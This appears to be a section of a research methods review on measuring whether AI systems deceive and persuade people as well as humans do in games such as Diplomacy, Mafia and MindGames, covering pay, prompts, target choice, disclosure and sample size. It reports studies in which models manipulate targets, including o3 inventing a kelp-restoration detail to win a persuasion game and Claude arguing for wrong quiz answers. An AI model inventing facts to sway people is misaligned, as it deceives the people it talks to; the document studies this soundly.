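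Comparing people and AI systems of equal tactical skill would also make persuasion rates easier to interpret, since a player who knows which moves are good can persuade others just by giving good advice. Cicero should have had this advantage in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, but its attempts at persuasion succeeded less often than people's. Its weakness was therefore probably in how it negotiated or in how people responded to a player they knew was a bot.

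## Payment and other reasons to win

Wongkamjan and colleagues paid their Diplomacy players a flat fee, so the people who persuaded others more often than Cicero did had no financial reason to win. They might have lied more or planned more carefully for a prize. Pay can change how hard people try, how closely they read other players' messages and how willing they are to lie, and it affects targets as well as baseline players. A bonus for winning at Mafia gives the mafiosi a reason to lie well and the townspeople a reason to catch them, so the detection rate might stay the same even though everyone is trying harder.

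### When a lie is worth telling

Suppose that winning pays a bonus B, and that a certain lie would raise a player's chance of winning by Δp. Lying also has a personal cost c, which covers guilt, fear of embarrassment and the effort of keeping a false story straight. Measured in dollars, the player lies when

B × Δp > c

If a lie raises a player's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, its expected value is $1 × 0.20 = $0.20 with a $1 bonus for winning and $20 × 0.20 = $4 with a $20 bonus. A player who would lie only for an expected gain of at least $1 would therefore lie for the $20 bonus but not for the $1 bonus.

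With flat pay B is zero, so the formula predicts no lies at all. Yet the people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games marked 318 of their own messages as lies. People also like to win, and the model needs a term w for what winning is worth to a player apart from the money:

(B + w) × Δp > c

For a hobbyist who values a win at $10, the same lie is worth $2 with no bonus, $2.20 with a $1 bonus and $6 with a $20 bonus. A small bonus therefore hardly affects people who already care about the game. It matters more for crowdworkers who don't care about it, but even for them it only justifies lies they hardly mind telling.

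How much a larger bonus increases lying in a group depends on how the personal costs vary among players. If w is zero and the costs are spread evenly between $0 and $5, 4% of players would tell this lie for the $1 bonus and 80% would for the $20 bonus. But if half the players don't mind lying in a game and the other half would never do it, 50% would lie for either bonus.

A bonus for winning also gives skilled liars more reason to lie than clumsy ones. If the bonus is $20, a lie that raises a novice's chance of winning by three percentage points is worth $0.60, while an expert's lie that raises it by 20 points is worth $4. Raising the bonus may therefore increase lying much more among experts than among novices, and widen the difference between an expert baseline and a novice one.

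### What the studies paid for

Four studies that tested people and language models on similar tasks paid their human participants quite differently. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 50 crowdworkers in China play 24 games that mix cooperation and conflict, including Werewolf and a simple form of poker. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, in which a persuader chooses what to reveal about three policy proposals to get a target, in this study a scripted bot, to pick the one the persuader prefers. The same team's follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), used human targets. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth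 different amounts to each player.

The table compares their terms with those of the Mafia and Diplomacy games.

| Study | Players | Terms | What the terms reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibraheem and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers | Flat fee, which eliminated players could collect straight away | Finishing, even by losing early |
| Cicero's 2022 league | webDiplomacy hobbyists | Voluntary play for a place in the rankings | League standing and enjoyment |
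| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Diplomacy forum members | At least $70 for a game of about three hours | Playing the whole game |
| Xie and colleagues | Chinese crowdworkers | CNY 25 an hour, with no performance bonus listed | Time spent |
| Moore and colleagues, 2025 | Prolific workers | $15 an hour plus $1 per successful persuasion | Persuading a bot |
| Moore and colleagues, 2026 | Prolific workers | $15 an hour plus $1 per successful persuasion, or $1 per best choice for targets | Persuading a person, or choosing well |
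| Qian and colleagues | Prolific workers | $4 plus the gains from one of two games | Profitable trades |

The flat fee in the Mafia games gave workers a financial reason to play badly. A worker who was voted out on the first day earned as much as one who survived to the end, and for less time. If the fee were $3, a worker who left after six minutes would have earned $30 an hour, while one who stayed for 18 minutes would have earned $10 an hour. A mafioso could therefore have earned more per hour by confessing and being voted out early.

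Hourly pay removes the reason to leave early but doesn't reward winning. The workers recruited by Xie and colleagues needed about 10 to 12 hours to finish, in sessions of up to two hours over several days. They played each game both with and without messages, which works out at 12 to 15 minutes per version. The researchers say the lack of a bonus would be a limitation, but argue that the visible payoffs and competition still gave people reasons to choose carefully.

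These workers do not seem to have stopped trying. Their behaviour score in Werewolf, an average of voting accuracy, survival, agreement among villagers and wins, was 87 out of 100, higher than that of any of the 11 models. They did much worse at poker, where they scored 72 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 90. A quarter of the poker score depended on bluffing with the worst card exactly a third of the time, which is the best rate in theory. Players who never bluffed got nothing for that part, as did players who bluffed two-thirds of the time. Low scorers may have disliked bluffing, misjudged how often to do it or seen no reason to work it out. A bonus for winning would have helped with only some of these problems.

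The scoring sometimes penalized moves that help a player win. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, a player earns the most points by betraying the other player at the end, when nobody can retaliate. Xie and colleagues deducted marks for this betrayal. If they had paid people for points, people might have played better and received lower marks on this measure as a result.

In the first MindGames study, the $1 bonus equaled four minutes' wages. If thinking harder raised a persuader's chance of success by 20 percentage points, it added $0.20 to their expected bonus, or 48 seconds' wages. Total bonuses averaged $0.82 per person. The software stopped persuaders from stating anything false, so they could earn the bonus by leaving out inconvenient facts but not by lying.

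In the follow-up, persuaders earned average bonuses of $0.55 in one experiment and $0.76 in another. Targets in the first of these were offered $1 whenever they made the best choice, which gave them a reason to resist, but they earned only $0.09 on average. Because the prize was so small and they won it so rarely, many may have stopped thinking about it.

Qian and colleagues offered by far the largest rewards for good play. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and the other colours had private values between $0.10 and $1. A player whose chips rose in value from $10 to $14 during a game gained $4. The researchers randomly drew one of the two games and paid the gains from it in cash, so an extra dollar of gains was worth $0.50 on average. People earned an average of $12.24 for half an hour, about two-thirds of it from trading.

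### Whether higher stakes change how people play

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of performance pay. Higher pay most often didn't change average performance, although it usually made results less variable. It helped most in tasks where people could do better just by trying harder, such as memory and judgement tasks. It also made people less generous.

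Very small rewards can lower performance. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 Israeli students a 50-question test. All of them received a fee for coming. Students offered no further reward answered 28.4 questions correctly on average, while those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1. The average was 34.7 with one shekel per correct answer and 34.1 with three. One explanation is that a tiny payment replaces the wish to do well with a judgment that the work isn't worth the money. A $1 bonus for persuasion might have a similar effect on some people, though it is much larger than a tenth of a shekel, which was then worth a few US cents.

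Large rewards can increase effort without improving results. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems with no reward, an ordinary laboratory reward or a very large one. The very large reward made people spend 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Diplomacy probably involves some tasks that mainly take effort and others that take skill. Paying players to win can get them to write to all six opponents and check who kept their promises, but it won't teach a newcomer how to persuade a neighbour to make a bad attack.

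Results from the bargaining game support the same conclusion. The average number of sensible opening trades rose from 37 with two colours of chip to 251 with four, but people reported about the same mental effort in every version and obtained a smaller share of the possible gains as colours were added. Qian and colleagues suggest that people relied on simple rules, such as swapping equal numbers of chips. The study had no flat-pay group, so we don't know whether people would have traded worse if their pay hadn't depended on their results.

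The best-known evidence on lying for money comes from Gneezy's *Deception* (2005). In each pair of students, the sender knew how two options would divide money between them, and the receiver chose an option knowing only what the sender claimed. Gneezy ran three versions with 75 pairs each. He also measured how often people chose the selfish division when they could do so without lying.

| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Chose the selfish division when no lie was needed |
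|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 tripled the rate of lying when the receiver's loss was fixed at $10, while raising the receiver's loss halved the rate when the gain was fixed at $1. The cost c in the model therefore depends partly on how much the victim loses. This complicates using prizes in games, because a larger prize raises both the liar's gain and the other players' loss.

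Hurkens and Kartik suggested a different explanation of these results in *Would I Lie to You?* (2009): some people never lie, and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. Larger gains would then increase lying only by making more people want the selfish division. Dividing the third column of the table by the fourth gives a rough estimate of the share of people wanting the selfish division who would lie for it: 55%, 40% and 58%. These shares differ much less than the raw rates, and they could not rule out their explanation using either Gneezy's data or their own new experiments. If it is correct, a larger prize might have little effect on lying in a game where everybody already wants to win.

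Stakes mattered little in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), in which Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. Most participants privately rolled a die or tossed a coin and reported the result, with higher reports earning more money. They could have lied freely, but on average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible payment, which was as high as $50 in some studies, made hardly any difference.

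Fear of exposure may explain part of this. In one version of the experiment in *Incentives and Cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) asked people to think of a number, roll a die and then say whether the two matched. Nobody could check the answer, and lying increased with the reward. When the experimenter could in principle find out the true result, larger rewards did not increase lying.

Strategic games differ from both kinds of experiment. The rules of Diplomacy and Mafia permit lying and the other players expect it, so people should be less reluctant to lie. But the software records every message, and Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to label their lies as they sent them. Someone who dislikes admitting to a lie might have told fewer. None of the game studies in the first table compared similar players on different pay, so the effect of money on manipulation in these games is still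 unknown. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning groups to receive no bonus, $1 or $20 for a win and keeping the rest of the game the same.

### Reputation, enjoyment and prizes

Hobbyists have reasons to win besides payment. They may want to impress people they will meet again, defend a rating or enjoy a clever betrayal. They also have reasons not to lie. A Diplomacy player who tricks a regular opponent tonight may find it harder to get an ally next week, which raises c. Anonymous play, as in Cicero's league, removes much of this deterrent.

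In Wongkamjan and colleagues' study, players lied more to the AI player, Cicero, than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, about 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to people. The researchers suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. Cicero was also the strongest opponent in most games, so deceiving it may have been more useful. Either way, the same people on the same pay lied at different rates depending on whom they were writing to, and a study that reported only one rate would give a misleading baseline.

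People also follow social norms when doing so costs them money, or seems to. The traders in the bargaining game were strangers who did not know whether they would meet again, and most of their pay depended on their gains. They still tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. In the survey, respondents mentioned maximising profit in 112 answers and working together in 56. Qian and colleagues point out that fair offers may also be profitable, since people expect others to reject unfair ones.

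Prizes for first place create a different problem because they reward gambling. Imagine a Diplomacy player with 6 of the 34 supply centres. Holding on would keep those six centres and leave a 2% chance of an eventual win. Betraying an ally would give a 15% chance of winning with 18 centres and an 85% chance of ending with none. The researchers have $70 to give away:

| Payment rule | Expected pay for holding on | Expected pay for the betrayal |
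|---|---|---|
| $70 shared out by supply centres | $12.35 | $5.56 |
| $70 to the winner only | $1.40 | $10.50 |

The player's skill and character are the same under both rules, but only the second rewards betrayal. Players would break more promises in a study that paid only the winner, and many of those promises would be broken by losing players with nothing left to protect. The tournament in Cicero's league encouraged risky play in a similar way by counting only each player's best three results.

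Prizes and rankings also need to match the AI's goal. If people play for first place while the AI tries to maximise its average number of centres, the people will take more risks and break more alliances. They would then look more treacherous than the AI even if both were equally good at deceiving. Researchers can avoid this by paying people in proportion to the score that the AI is built or told to maximise.

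### Instructions for people and AI systems

An AI system doesn't spend a bonus, so its closest equivalent to a reason to win comes from its training and the instructions in its prompt. The wording of the prompt therefore matters as much as pay does for people. Telling a model to win by any means is like offering a person a large bonus plus permission to lie. If researchers give a model that prompt but ask people to play naturally for a flat fee, the two groups are doing different tasks.

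The following invented rates of successful deception show how far this can distort a comparison.

| | Told to play naturally | Told to win by any means the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12% | 25% |
| People | 15% | 22% |

When both sides play naturally, the AI trails people by three points, but it leads by three when both try to win by any means. Comparing an AI instructed to win by any means with people playing naturally would show a ten-point lead, most of it due to the instructions.

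Equal instructions remove this difference and are easy to check. Moore and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same description of the game, and Qian and colleagues adapted their basic prompts directly from the human instructions. Using equal instructions tests how a model behaves without special preparation, which is how most people use one. It also prevents researchers from comparing a model whose prompt they spent weeks improving with people who read a page of rules once.

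The same instructions can still affect people and models differently. Moore and colleagues suspected that many people had trouble reading and understanding theirs. Some participants never persuaded the bot, while others always did. The game also limited messages to 300 characters. People could not send longer messages, but the software cut off the models' longer ones, sometimes mid-word.

Training can also affect how a model interprets an instruction. In the bargaining game, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, often offered several chips for one and sometimes proposed trades that would lose them money. Qian and colleagues suspect that training on helpful, cooperative conversations was partly responsible. A model trained to be agreeable might need more encouragement to bargain hard than a person, who only needs to be told that the aim is to make a profit.

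The alternative is to test each side at its best. This suits questions about misuse, because a fraudster would try many prompts and keep the one that worked. Testing with equal, neutral instructions could badly underestimate the danger.

MindGames shows how much changes to the task can affect a model's success. Under the ordinary instructions, when persuaders had to discover what the bot knew and wanted, people succeeded in 29% of games and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in about 20%. Moore and colleagues then tested the model on changed versions of the task, with 20 games each. Its success rose to 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and to 80% when it had to choose each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. A hint that it might want to ask questions did not help. The two successful changes took the model from behind people to far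 ahead of them, and the gains are too large to be luck even with only 20 games per version.

However, the researchers did not give people the same help as the model. Someone who had watched a successful game might also have realised that asking what the other player wants is useful. The menu of choices also changed the task, because it showed the model on every turn that it could ask. The fair comparison for a model given a worked example is a person who has seen the same example, preferably one who has also played a practice game and is offered a bonus large enough to care about.

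Better prompts don't always matter this much. Qian and colleagues also had the models draft several trades and choose among them, but this made little difference. GPT-4o groups with no special preparation obtained 62% of the possible gains in the three-colour game, and human groups obtained 59%. The researchers left two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, out of the main comparison because neither could reliably propose valid trades. The problem may have been the format rather than bargaining, and testing the models at their best would have meant trying to fix it.

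Someone can always try another prompt or hire a better coach, so "best" has no natural limit. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance how much preparation each side gets, and to choose prompts using different games from those in the final comparison. Suppose they test five prompts in 20 games each, and every prompt would succeed half the time in the long run. The best of the five will score about 63% on average through luck alone. If they report that score against a human rate of 50%, the AI appears to lead by 13 points when the two are equal. The same thing happens on the human side when researchers try several bonuses or coaching methods and report only the group that did best.

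## The people being manipulated

In the MindGames task, people were better than OpenAI's o3 at persuading a programmed bot whose wishes the persuader had to discover. When the targets were human, o3 did at least as well as people. The choice of targets, like the choice of baseline players, can therefore determine which side looks more manipulative.

### A programmed target

Each MindGames scenario has three policy proposals, and each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety, development speed and public trust of language models. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target starts with only five. Suppose the target likes all three things and at first prefers proposal C. If it learns that A speeds up development and that C makes the models less safe, it switches to A, the proposal the persuader wants it to choose. If it also learns that B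 increases both speed and trust, it chooses B and the persuader fails.

A persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others, while the remaining five make no difference. Someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of never revealing a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the chance of revealing both helpful facts, given that no harmful one has been revealed. The result is highest, at 7.5%, when n = 6.

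Moore and colleagues used a bot as the target in their 2025 study. It answered questions truthfully, accepted every fact and chose whatever best suited its assigned values, but it volunteered nothing and rhetoric had no effect on it. Persuaders could see the bot's information and values in the "revealed" condition but had to ask for them in the "hidden" condition. People did better than o1-preview in the hidden games, but in the revealed games the model succeeded 78% of the time and people only 22%. The model was good at choosing facts once it had the bot's values, but its questions seldom covered all the information it needed.

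### The same game with human targets

In 2026, Moore and colleagues tested o3 against the same bot and then against workers from Prolific. In one experiment the workers role-played assigned values, and in another they followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
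|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

In the hidden condition, o3 trailed human persuaders by 23 points when the target was the bot but led them by 17 points when the targets were role-playing humans. The 17-point lead could be chance, because it comes from only 43 games with o3 and 44 with human persuaders. The 40-point swing between the two kinds of target is harder to explain by chance, because it is about three and a half standard errors if we treat the games as independent.

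o3 did not succeed by learning to ask better questions. It asked role-playing targets only 0.4 questions per hidden game about what they knew or wanted, compared with 4.7 when it faced the bot. People often volunteer such information. They may also agree to the persuader's proposal when two options suit them equally well, whereas the bot always kept its earlier choice in a tie.

The researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen given the same facts as the role-playing targets. In the hidden condition, it would have accepted the proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the persuaders' success with human targets therefore came from something that didn't work on the bot.

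o3 may have persuaded targets partly by making up details. In one example conversation, it told a target that an ocean energy proposal would spend 2% of its revenue on restoring kelp beds and coral. o3 made this up, since the game specifies only whether a proposal helps or harms marine life. The target chose o3's proposal, but a single conversation can't show how often o3 invented details or whether this one affected the choice.

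Following the persuader's advice wasn't necessarily a mistake. Judged by their assigned values, the role-playing targets never chose worse than the bot would have, and they chose better in 19% of games. The MindGames success rate measures influence over a choice, whether or not that influence was deceptive or harmful.

### Inattentive targets

Moore and colleagues asked human targets to make a first choice before they received any messages, and excluded games in which that choice did not fit the target's values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of the 370 with real values. Some of these targets had probably misunderstood the task, and the survey may have measured others' values inaccurately.

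In the experiment with real values, the exclusions removed 75% of o3's games but only 49% of the human persuaders' games. o3 can't have caused this difference, because the targets made their first choices before reading anything it wrote. The two groups of targets may have differed by chance, since each person could play up to five games and one confused person could account for several exclusions. The exclusions also left very few games, so o3's 94% success rate comes from only 18 games, 17 of them successes.

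In the hidden condition with real values, o3 did significantly better than people when all the completed games were included, but with the planned exclusions the difference was small enough to be chance. Including everyone isn't clearly the better choice, because some of the excluded targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start and needed no persuasion.

A simple model shows what inattentive targets do to a comparison. Suppose that targets choose between two options, that a share r of them choose at random, and that the rest give in at a rate s. The measured success rate is then

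(1 − r)s + r/2

If all the targets pay attention, a strong manipulator with s = 30% leads a weak one with s = 10% by 20 points. If 40% of the targets choose at random, the two score 38% and 26%. Both look more successful than they are, and the gap between them shrinks to 12 points. Very gullible targets also hide differences between manipulators, because two manipulators who persuade nearly everyone get nearly the same score.

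One remedy is to measure what targets do when nobody tries to influence them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Prolific workers took a ten-question quiz either alone, with a human persuader, or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader. The persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

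When persuaders argued for a wrong answer, Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 points compared with people who took the quiz alone, and human persuaders lowered it by 7.8. By this measure, Claude's deception was almost twice as effective as people's. Quiz takers chose the persuader's wrong answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a person, a ratio of only about 1.3. But many of those choices were mistakes they would have made anyway, since people who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong.

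### Drawing targets from one pool

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned quiz takers from a single pool to the three groups. Without random assignment, one manipulator's targets may be more attentive or knowledgeable than another's. In the model above, suppose that an AI and a person each persuade 20% of attentive targets. If 40% of the AI's targets choose at random and none of the person's do, the AI will score 32% and the person 20%, even though they are equally skilled.

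The follow-up experiment by Liu and colleagues was weaker because it tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, on new quiz takers but reused the human persuaders' results from the first experiment. Any difference between the two groups of quiz takers would therefore look like a difference between DeepSeek and people.

In a group game, researchers can't as easily give each manipulator a separate set of targets. They can instead recruit all the targets from one list and randomly decide whether the AI or a baseline player takes a particular seat. In Mafia, for example, half the games could have an AI mafioso and half a human one. Researchers should randomize after any test of whether people understand the rules, so that excluding those who fail can't make the groups uneven.

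### Telling targets about the AI

Players may treat another player differently if they know it is a machine, whatever it writes. This is partly why Bakhtin and colleagues kept Cicero's identity secret. In their earlier experiments with the silent version of Diplomacy, some players had tried to find the bot so they could attack it, though they often failed. The researchers expected players who knew about Cicero would also look for it and might favour it or refuse to work with it. They also kept the secret to see whether Cicero could pass for a human.

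Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players about Cicero. The players lied to it at more than twice the rate at which they lied to people, though not six times, as the published shares of all messages (3.7% and 0.6%) might suggest. By the end of the game, their guesses about which opponents were bots had reached an average F-score of 0.81. An F-score combines precision P, the share of suspected bots that really were bots, with recall R, the share of bots that the player suspected:

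F = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect guesser scores 1, but a player who makes no effort to tell bots from people can also score well when there are many bots. In a game with four Ciceros and three people, which is about the average mix, each person has six opponents, four of them bots. Someone who labels all six as bots has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F-score of 0.80. The rise from 0.58 after the first turn may therefore partly reflect players calling more opponents bots, rather than getting better at telling them apart. Players agreed in only 29% of survey responses that they could identify all the AIs. Reporting how often players mistook a person for a bot would be more informative.

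Even imperfect guesses about whether Cicero was human could account for part of its ten-point deficit in persuasion. If Cicero would have persuaded 17% of targets who believed it was human, instead of the 10.9% it did persuade, disclosure would explain about six of the ten points. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded players' guesses throughout the game, so they could check whether Cicero persuaded people more often when they thought it was human. A higher rate would not prove that this belief made the difference, because more natural messages may both pass for human and persuade better.

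To separate the effect of the label from that of the messages, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other the same. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), all the players were human, but the researchers told them that some were AI or under AI control. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) put three people in a group with a simple bot labelled either "human" or "AI". Over ten rounds of a game in which players could contribute to a shared fund, people's cooperation depended on how the group behaved and not on the label.

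Conversation may also reduce the effect of the label. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Chatting before play raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, about the same as with a human partner. People tended to match a human partner's behaviour, but they cooperated with the AI whatever it did. Unconditional cooperation is easy to exploit, so an openly labelled AI might have an advantage in some games. Diplomacy gives players more reason to distrust a bot, because only one player can win outright and the bot may be the strongest.

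### Consent and debriefing

Hiding the AI prevents players from deciding whether to play against it. The webDiplomacy site told its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players, but Cicero's opponents learned only afterwards that they had played against it. Bakhtin and colleagues then asked players for permission to publish their conversations with Cicero and gave them a way to contact the researchers, but by then it was too late for the players to avoid the game.

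Liu and colleagues compromised by telling quiz takers that their partner could be another participant or an AI, and that the partner's input might not be helpful. This was true for everyone with a partner, and it gave the human and AI persuaders the same label. However, it may also make targets suspicious of human persuaders, who may then succeed less often than they would in ordinary conversation. For a fair comparison, this is usually a smaller problem than labelling only one side as a machine.

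A debriefing after a manipulation study also needs to correct any false beliefs the targets picked up. If an AI invented facts about ocean energy, people who learn only that they talked to an AI still won't know which facts were false. Researchers should give targets the correct information and, where possible, check that they understood it.

### New and experienced targets

Targets can learn to resist a manipulator, so the length of a study affects its result. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question. On that trend, it would be about four points by the tenth question. With a single question, Liu and colleagues would have found a much larger lead than their ten-question average of 7.6 points.

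Most of this decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a false argument from a person barely changed how often they later followed that person. People who confidently reject false arguments may simply know more, but that would have affected the figures for human persuaders too.

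Learning depends on whether targets can find out that they were misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently helpful model 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

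Players in strategic games usually get some feedback on whether they were deceived. In Diplomacy, for example, orders become public, as do the roles of eliminated players in Mafia. Targets in these games may therefore become wary faster than people who get bad advice from a chatbot and never discover that it was wrong. A low rate of manipulation late in a Diplomacy game does not show that the same system would be harmless when people can't check what it tells them.

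Experience can also carry over from one game to the next. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that returning players identified Cicero better than first-timers, whose average F-score reached 0.77 by the end. Repeated tests can therefore be unfair to the AI, because a target who plays five games meets the same Cicero each time but may meet different people, which gives the target more chances to learn Cicero's habits than any baseline player's. Researchers could make the comparison fair by using each target only once, or by having targets also meet the same baseline player repeatedly.

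General familiarity with AI is different from experience with one system. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short lesson in which people played a language model in training. The lesson cut the odds that an AI would persuade them by 42%. If half of untrained people would be persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. People who reported more experience with AI were not clearly harder to persuade, so asking recruits how often they use chatbots may be a poor way to find resistant targets.

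New targets suit a study of a stranger who approaches someone once, such as a fraudster. To study an assistant or opponent that people meet every week, researchers need returning targets and should report results from the first meeting separately. In either case, researchers should not use experience with the game as a proxy for experience with the AI, because a Diplomacy veteran may never have talked to a machine during a game, and a novice may know the AI's writing style well.

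### AI systems in place of human targets

Using AI systems as targets avoids most problems of recruitment and consent, but these systems may be swayed by things that would not sway a person. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested simulated targets with a "naive" persuader that repeated one sentence, such as "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition. An ordinary language model playing the target changed its stated belief more after this repetition than after arguments from GPT-5. In a debate about internet censorship, repetition moved the target by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 0.01.

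The researchers then ranked the naive persuader against five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It came second of six when the target was an ordinary language model, and first when the target's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. It came last against a third target, which the researchers built to track several related beliefs and update them by fixed rules after each message. Researchers who used only one of these targets could therefore misidentify the most dangerous persuader.

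The rule-based target gives a more plausible ranking, but there is limited evidence that it behaves like a person. A language model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations. But it was hardly more accurate than the ordinary language models at predicting how particular people's beliefs would change. No people faced the naive persuader, so its last-place ranking is still a prediction about how humans would respond.

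An average simulated person would also hide how much real targets differ. In the same project, the researchers tracked people's beliefs while they talked to GPT-5. In one group of 44 people, beliefs hardly moved, but in another group of 40, they moved a lot early on and then partly back. A manipulator who strongly influences half the population is a different danger from one who slightly influences everybody, even if the average change is the same.

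An AI opponent takes part in the game, but it doesn't feel embarrassed about changing its mind in public, and its failure to spot a lie doesn't show that a person would have believed the lie. Using AI judges, as in Kao and colleagues' Mafia study, leaves out even more because they only read transcripts.

Simulated targets are still useful for finding software faults and choosing which situations to test with people. Before relying on their results, researchers should test several persuaders on both simulated and human targets and check that the persuaders rank in the same order. One persuader should be very weak, such as one that only repeats its claim. If it sways simulated targets more than good arguments do, those targets are clearly a poor substitute for people.

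## Sample size, repeated players and reporting

Even with suitable baseline players and targets, researchers need enough games to tell a real difference from luck. Kao and colleagues compared 35 AI games of Mafia with 28 human games. To reliably detect a gap as small as the one they reported, they would have needed about 960 games of each kind.

### How many games a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan a study to have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a difference of a given size when there is one. The second figure is the study's power. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for comparing two rates, p and q. If all observations are independent, each group needs

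n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the Mafia study, the judge named at least one mafioso in 52.27% of the AI transcripts and 58.62% of the human ones, so the calculation is:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.5227 × 0.4773 + 0.5862 × 0.4138 = 0.492
- (0.5862 − 0.5227)² = 0.00403
- 7.84 × 0.492 / 0.00403 = 957, or about 960 games per group

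With only 35 and 28 games in the two groups, the study had about 8% power to detect a true gap of 6.4 percentage points, the size it reported. The observed gap would have had to be about 25 points, roughly four times as large, to be statistically significant. A study this small will usually miss a modest difference and will exaggerate any it does find.

The required number falls quickly as the gap grows. If the judge catches human mafiosi in 58.6% of games, the formula gives:

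| How much less often the judge catches the AI | Games needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,540 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 95 |
| 30 points | 39 |

When calculating sample size, researchers should use the smallest gap between the AI and the human comparison group that would matter to them, because a gap found in an earlier small study may be mostly luck.

Even with an unlimited number of AI games, Kao and colleagues could have reliably detected only gaps of about 26 points or more, because they had just 28 human games. AI games are easy to add, so the number of human games usually limits how small a gap a study can detect.

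A claim that AI and people are equally good also needs a large sample. Researchers have to show that any difference is smaller than some margin, which they should choose beforehand, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does when testing whether a model's behaviour has changed. For a margin of 10 percentage points and success rates near 50%, a standard test needs about 430 games per group. The claim that an agent matched experts at Werewolf was based on only 20 games.

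### The day-1 difference

The cleanest comparison in the Mafia study is day 1, because every game contributes exactly one transcript. The judge named at least one mafioso in 11 of 35 AI games (31.4%) and 13 of 28 human games (46.4%), a gap of 15 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.314 × 0.686 / 35 + 0.464 × 0.536 / 28) = 0.123

The 95% confidence interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 12.3, or from −9 to 39 points. The AI mafiosi could therefore have been much harder to catch than the human ones, or somewhat easier.

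This interval relies on an approximation that works poorly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still works when rates are near 0% or 100%. Combining Wilson intervals for the two day-1 rates gives a range of −9 to 37 points, so the conclusion stays the same.

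The choice between the usual formula and the Wilson interval matters more for the judge's attempts to name both mafiosi, which failed in all 35 AI games on day 1. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the judge could never succeed, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 10%.

### Why messages, days and seats are not independent

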